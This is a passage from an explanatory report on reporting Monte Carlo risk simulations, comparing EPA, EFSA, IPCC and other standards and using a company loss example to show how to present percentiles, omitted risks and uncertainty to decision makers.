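Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Different decisions may call for different structures, and differences between models' results can show which assumptions matter most. Models with very different totals may also support the same choice. If one model estimates yearly damage at $1 billion and another at $20 billion, but in both, faster software repairs prevent more damage than staff training, a company has some reason to start with the repairs. That reason is weaker if the models rely on the same experts or the same untested links between test scores and attacks.

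Jackson and colleagues add that many current results may be lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, which nobody has been able to check. A company can still use a lower bound to decide which danger to tackle first, but not to show that an AI system is safe enough to release, because scenarios outside the model could push the total risk over a regulator's limit.

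## How to report simulation results

A company that receives a simulated damage figure cannot tell whether the figure is a mean, a mode or a lower bound unless the report specifies which. Regulators and scientific bodies have written rules for such reports since the 1990s. The rules overlap considerably, but none of the main sets requires everything a reader needs.

### What the main standards require

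Burmaster and Anderson (1994), in *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques*, proposed 14 principles for simulations of the risk from chemicals in the environment. They wanted readers to be able to distinguish an analyst's assumptions from the data. In 1997, the EPA set eight conditions for accepting such simulations. For example, analysts must justify each input distribution and give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result.

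The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires every EFSA assessment to state the uncertainties identified and how they affect the conclusion, whether or not the assessment uses simulation. A separate EFSA checklist explains how to present the results.

The IPCC's 2010 guidance for its authors defines a scale of terms for probability, in which "virtually certain" means at least 99%. A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, rates the evidence and how far experts agree about it. EFSA adapted its probability scale from the IPCC's but removed the overlap between ranges, so "likely" means 66–90% in an EFSA opinion and 66–100% in an IPCC report.

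| | Burmaster and Anderson | EPA | EFSA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Justify each distribution | Justify each distribution and disclose expert judgement | List all identified uncertainties and how the experts assessed them | Rate the evidence and agreement |
| Dependence | Discuss moderate to strong correlations | Account for it, or test a range of assumptions | Estimate it, or use bounds that hold for any dependence | No specific rule |
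| Tails | Check that they are stable | Check stability and discuss the quality of the tail data | Give the 95th percentile and the chance of passing any important limit | Describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects |
| Limits of the model | Discuss them | Test plausible alternatives and state what is missing | Include them in the final probability, or describe them beside it | Reflect them in the confidence rating |

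The largest difference concerns the limits of the model. EPA accepts a written list of the uncertainties that a simulation leaves out. Benford and colleagues want the experts to allow for as many of these as they can in the final probability, using judgement where they have no data. For the rest, the experts must explain the cause and what they assumed, but may not call the effect "minor" or "unlikely", because if they know enough to say so, they can include it in the probability, at least roughly.

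The standards also leave gaps. EPA requires analysts to show that their results are stable but sets no tolerance. EFSA's standard table gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, but not the mean. For the lognormal loss used throughout, with a median of $10 million, the 75th percentile is $27.5 million and the mean is $30.8 million, so a reader of that table would probably underestimate the mean. The IPCC's rules don't cover the number of runs or the dependence between inputs, because its authors assess published research rather than run a model of their own.

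None of the four calls for the analyst to state how serious the consequences of errors would be. A 1990 book by Granger Morgan and Max Henrion comes close, with ten commandments for policy analysis that include being explicit about decision criteria. EpiX Analytics' *10 Golden Rules* reprints the commandments.

Regulators were wary of the method at first. EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, written for one of the agency's regional offices, allows simulation only as an optional addition to the usual single estimate. It also requires analysts to submit their plan before running the model, which makes it harder to adjust the inputs after seeing the results. By 2014, the agency was encouraging wider use of probabilistic methods (EPA, 2014).

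The usual single estimate can be far out in the tail. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) describes a study of chloroform in soil that used New Jersey's cautious values for three inputs. The estimated cancer risk was 8.3 in a million, almost nine times the 95th percentile of a simulation. Few people have high values for every input, so multiplying high values together can give a risk that almost nobody would face. EPA therefore wants analysts to mark the single estimate on the simulated distribution.

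### Choosing and labelling the numbers

A sound report starts with the decision, because the decision determines which number matters. Suppose a company is choosing how much cash to hold against next year's losses, which follow the lognormal distribution. If a dollar of shortfall costs it 19 times as much as a dollar of idle cash, it should hold the 95th percentile of losses, or $118 million.

The report should still give the mean, the median and several upper percentiles, all clearly labelled, because other readers have different decisions to make. Someone budgeting for 50 similar companies, for example, needs the mean.

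An exceedance curve lets readers find the chance of exceeding a limit the analyst didn't consider. A lender may care about losses above $50 million and an insurer about losses above $500 million, and both can use the same curve. If each run produces a time series, as in an epidemic model, the analyst should first extract the relevant quantity from each run, such as the peak.

The number of runs means little without the sampling error, because some models need far more runs than others. *Assessment of heavy metals accumulation in agricultural soil* compared separate simulations of the same model. The means and upper percentiles differed by more than 1% with 5,000 runs but agreed to within 1% with 10,000. For the lognormal loss, however, a standard error of 1% requires about 85,000 runs for the mean and 314,000 for the 99th percentile.

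EPA advises analysts to use more runs than seem necessary, repeat the simulation with different random numbers, and record the seed, the starting value that lets others generate the same draws. If the tail still doesn't stabilize, the analyst should look at the tails of the inputs, where data are usually scarcest.

### Showing what the model assumes and leaves out

A report should give separate numbers for variability and uncertainty. The EFSA checklist gives the example of a pesticide, carbendazim, in apples eaten by toddlers. The model simulated 10,000 "toddler-days", each representing what one child ate on one day. Its median estimate was 10 toddler-days with intake above the safe level, and the experts were 95% certain that the true number was between 1 and 40. The 10 in 10,000 reflects variability between children and days, while the range from 1 to 40 shows how uncertain the experts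 were about that number. The range covered only five sources of uncertainty, and the experts judged the others separately.

The company's percentiles describe how losses vary between good and bad years. The company is also unsure how wide that variation is, since its records fit any log standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.8. It should report how the percentiles change over that range, and say so if it combines this uncertainty with the year-to-year variation in one distribution.

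Analysts should also disclose which inputs they treated as independent. *Dietary Exposure of the Taiwan Population to Mercury Content in Various Seafood*, for example, states that the researchers assumed independence largely because they had too little data. Readers also need to know how much the assumption affects the results.

Sometimes a simple bound is enough. In an example from Benford and colleagues, there is less than a 10% chance that food contains over 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that someone eats over 0.2 kilograms a day. A person can take in more than 2 milligrams a day only if at least one of those limits is exceeded. The chance of taking in that much is therefore below 15%, however the two quantities are related.

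The table compares the company's model with three versions that add the supplier failure it omits, which has a 10% chance each year of causing another $92 million in losses. In the first, the failure is independent of other losses. In the second, it happens only in the worst tenth of years. In the third, it is again independent, but the lognormal curve is replaced with a Pareto curve that has the same median and 95th percentile.

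| $ million | Model output | Independent failure | Failure in worst years | Pareto curve, independent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Mean | 31 | 40 | 40 | No finite mean |
| 95th percentile | 118 | 140 | 210 | 140 |
| 99th percentile | 328 | 341 | 420 | 670 |

The link between the supplier and other losses doesn't affect the mean, but it raises the 95th percentile by half. Switching to the Pareto curve leaves the 95th percentile unchanged and almost doubles the 99th. For a company that needs the 95th percentile, the link therefore matters more than the shape of the far tail. An insurer covering losses above $300 million would need to consider both.

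Sensitivity tests show which inputs deserve more research. With an independent failure and the lognormal curve, halving the 10% chance of failure lowers the 95th percentile from $140 million to $131 million, and doubling it raises the percentile to $154 million. Raising the log standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.8 moves the percentile from $111 million to $208 million. The company would therefore learn more from better records of past losses than from a more precise estimate of the supplier's reliability. After such tests, EPA lets analysts fix unimportant inputs at a single value if they list those inputs and explain the choice.

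The report should show the model's output of $118 million and the adjusted forecast of $140 million side by side, as the AI Futures Project does with its dates for advanced AI. If the report gave only the adjusted forecast, readers could not tell how much of it came from the simulation and how much from judgement. They would have to guess what the analysts believed if they saw only the model's output.

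*BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an EFSA opinion on mad cow disease, follows the same sequence. A simulation estimated how much infectivity gelatine from one infected animal could contain, and the experts then agreed on a probability that also allowed for what the model omitted. Similarly, in 2013 the IPCC described the range covering 90% of its climate models' temperature projections as only "likely", to allow for additional uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models.

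Such judgements need a stated reason, or they are open to the criticism that Bernanke made of the skew in the Bank of England's fan charts. They don't have to take much work. EFSA's experts had many substances to assess for *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, so they agreed on probabilities in group discussions instead of using a formal procedure.

The last step is to publish the code, the inputs and the random seed. Poulter notes that a reader can partly check a single estimate with a hand calculator, but can't easily check a simulation. She also warns that the volume of inputs and outputs can obscure the assumptions. Outsiders found several faults in the *AI 2027* model because they could run it themselves. A company that can't release confidential data can publish the code with made-up inputs, so others can at least check the calculation.

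### The example rewritten

A misleading report of the company's results could be a single sentence:

> After one million simulations, we find that next year's loss will most likely be about $1 million.

The sentence correctly reports the mode, but 93% of the runs gave a larger loss, and the large number of runs lends the figure an authority that has nothing to do with whether it suits the decision. It also doesn't mention the supplier. A better report takes about 100 words:

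> A reserve of $140 million would cover next year's losses with 95% probability. Our model alone gives $118 million (one million runs, sampling error under $1 million), but it omits our main supplier's possible failure, which we consider 10% likely and unrelated to other losses. If the failure came only in bad years, we would need $210 million. Uncertainty about how much losses vary gives a range of $111–208 million. The median loss is $12 million, the mean is $40 million, and the 99th percentile is $341 million. A heavier-tailed model gives a 99th percentile of $670 million and no finite mean. We have not included cyberattacks. We attach the exceedance curve and code.

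The reserve comes first because the board has to decide on it. The sentence on cyberattacks contains no opinion about their size, as Benford and colleagues recommend when experts can't estimate an effect. The full report should explain why the company couldn't estimate their size and what information would help.

### How readers understand uncertainty

People can misread even a correct report, and researchers have tested several ways of showing a distribution. One is the quantile dot plot, which divides the distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so a reader can estimate a probability by counting. In the company's model, one dot lies above $100 million, and the exact probability of exceeding that amount is 6%. When the model includes an independent supplier failure, two dots lie above $100 million and the exact probability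 is 11%.

Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced these dot plots in 2016 to show predictions of when a bus will arrive. In a controlled experiment, people read probabilities from different charts. The variance of their estimates was about 1.15 times as high with density curves as with dot plots. That is a modest improvement, but people were also more confident in their answers when they used dot plots.

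A 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested how displays of uncertainty affect decisions. People repeatedly chose when to leave for a bus and were paid according to the outcome. Those who saw dot plots with 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative curves did nearly as well, and both formats beat written probability statements, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

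The result for cumulative curves conflicts with EFSA's advice to keep density and cumulative curves out of material for non-technical readers because they are easy to misunderstand. EFSA recommends box plots for readers with some background. The difference may come from practice, since the people in the bus experiment used the same kind of chart many times, whereas a board member may see one once a year. An analyst can avoid the problem by writing two or three probabilities next to the curve.

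Bus delays are also much less skewed than many risks. In a 20-dot plot, the highest dot represents the 97.5th percentile, which is $189 million in the company's model, so no dot shows the losses of $328 million or more that occur in 1% of runs. Even 100 dots would show only one such loss. A box plot whose whiskers end at the 5th and 95th percentiles leaves out the runs that contribute 44% of the mean. For skewed losses, either chart needs an exceedance curve or the extreme percentiles beside it.

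The choice of interval can cause a different mistake. In experiments published in 2020, Jake Hofman and colleagues showed some people a treatment's results with a 95% confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, and others a prediction interval, which describes how much individual outcomes vary. Those who saw the confidence interval overestimated the treatment's effect compared with the other group and were willing to pay more for it.

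The same confusion could easily arise with a Monte Carlo study. A million runs of the company's model give a 95% interval for the mean of $30.6 million to $31.0 million, but 90% of the simulated losses lie between $0.85 million and $118 million. Someone who takes the narrow interval for a forecast of next year's loss will think the company faces almost no risk. The report should show the spread of outcomes prominently and put the sampling error in a note.

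Verbal descriptions of probability are also unreliable on their own. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences that used the IPCC's terms. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but their readings were closer to the official meanings when the sentences also gave the numerical range. EFSA puts the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because research has found that people understand this order more consistently.

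Admitting uncertainty may reduce the public's trust less than officials sometimes fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the figure could be higher or lower, and numerical ranges did little harm.

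These experiments concerned estimates of present facts, so they don't show how people would react to a forecast whose upper end is a hundred times its lower end. They do suggest that a numerical range is safer than a vague warning. The experiments also measured trust on first reading, and an organization that gives a single number and turns out to be badly wrong may lose more trust later than it would have lost at the start by giving a range.

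### When decision makers want one number

Busy people often object, reasonably, that they can't act on a distribution. A company must hold a particular amount of cash, and a regulator must approve a product or refuse it. The analyst can usually meet this objection by working out which number the decision requires.

| Decision | Number to put first |
|---|---|
| Add up costs over many projects, or compare total costs with total benefits | Mean |
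| Hold a reserve when a shortfall costs more than idle money | Percentile set by the ratio of the two costs |
| Approve or refuse something that must stay within a limit | Probability of exceeding the limit |
| Restrict how bad the worst cases are on average | Expected shortfall |
| Give a date or cost that is equally likely to prove too low or too high | Median |
| Pick one of several categories when all mistakes are equally costly | Mode |

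Reporting a single number works badly when the analyst has to choose it without knowing the decision it will inform. EPA's regional guidance describes a case in which the estimated risk is so close to the legal limit that slightly different assumptions would move it across the limit and change the decision. The analyst who chose the assumptions has then in effect made a decision that belongs to the manager.

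Even a yes-or-no answer can rest on an explicit probability. Benford and colleagues let experts give an unqualified answer, such as "safe", if they and the decision makers share an understanding of how certain the experts must be. Decision makers then get a short answer and have a say in how much doubt is acceptable. If the required level were 95%, the experts could call a product safe when they were 97% certain, but at 80% they would have to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion.

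Layering a report also lets readers with little time stop early. EPA suggests a one-page summary with a graph, then an executive summary, then the full report. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), what decision makers most need to know about uncertainty is the range of possible answers and how likely they are. A one-page summary has room for both. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that at a workshop in November 2021, risk managers from the European Commission and national authorities stressed how useful accessible information about uncertainty is.
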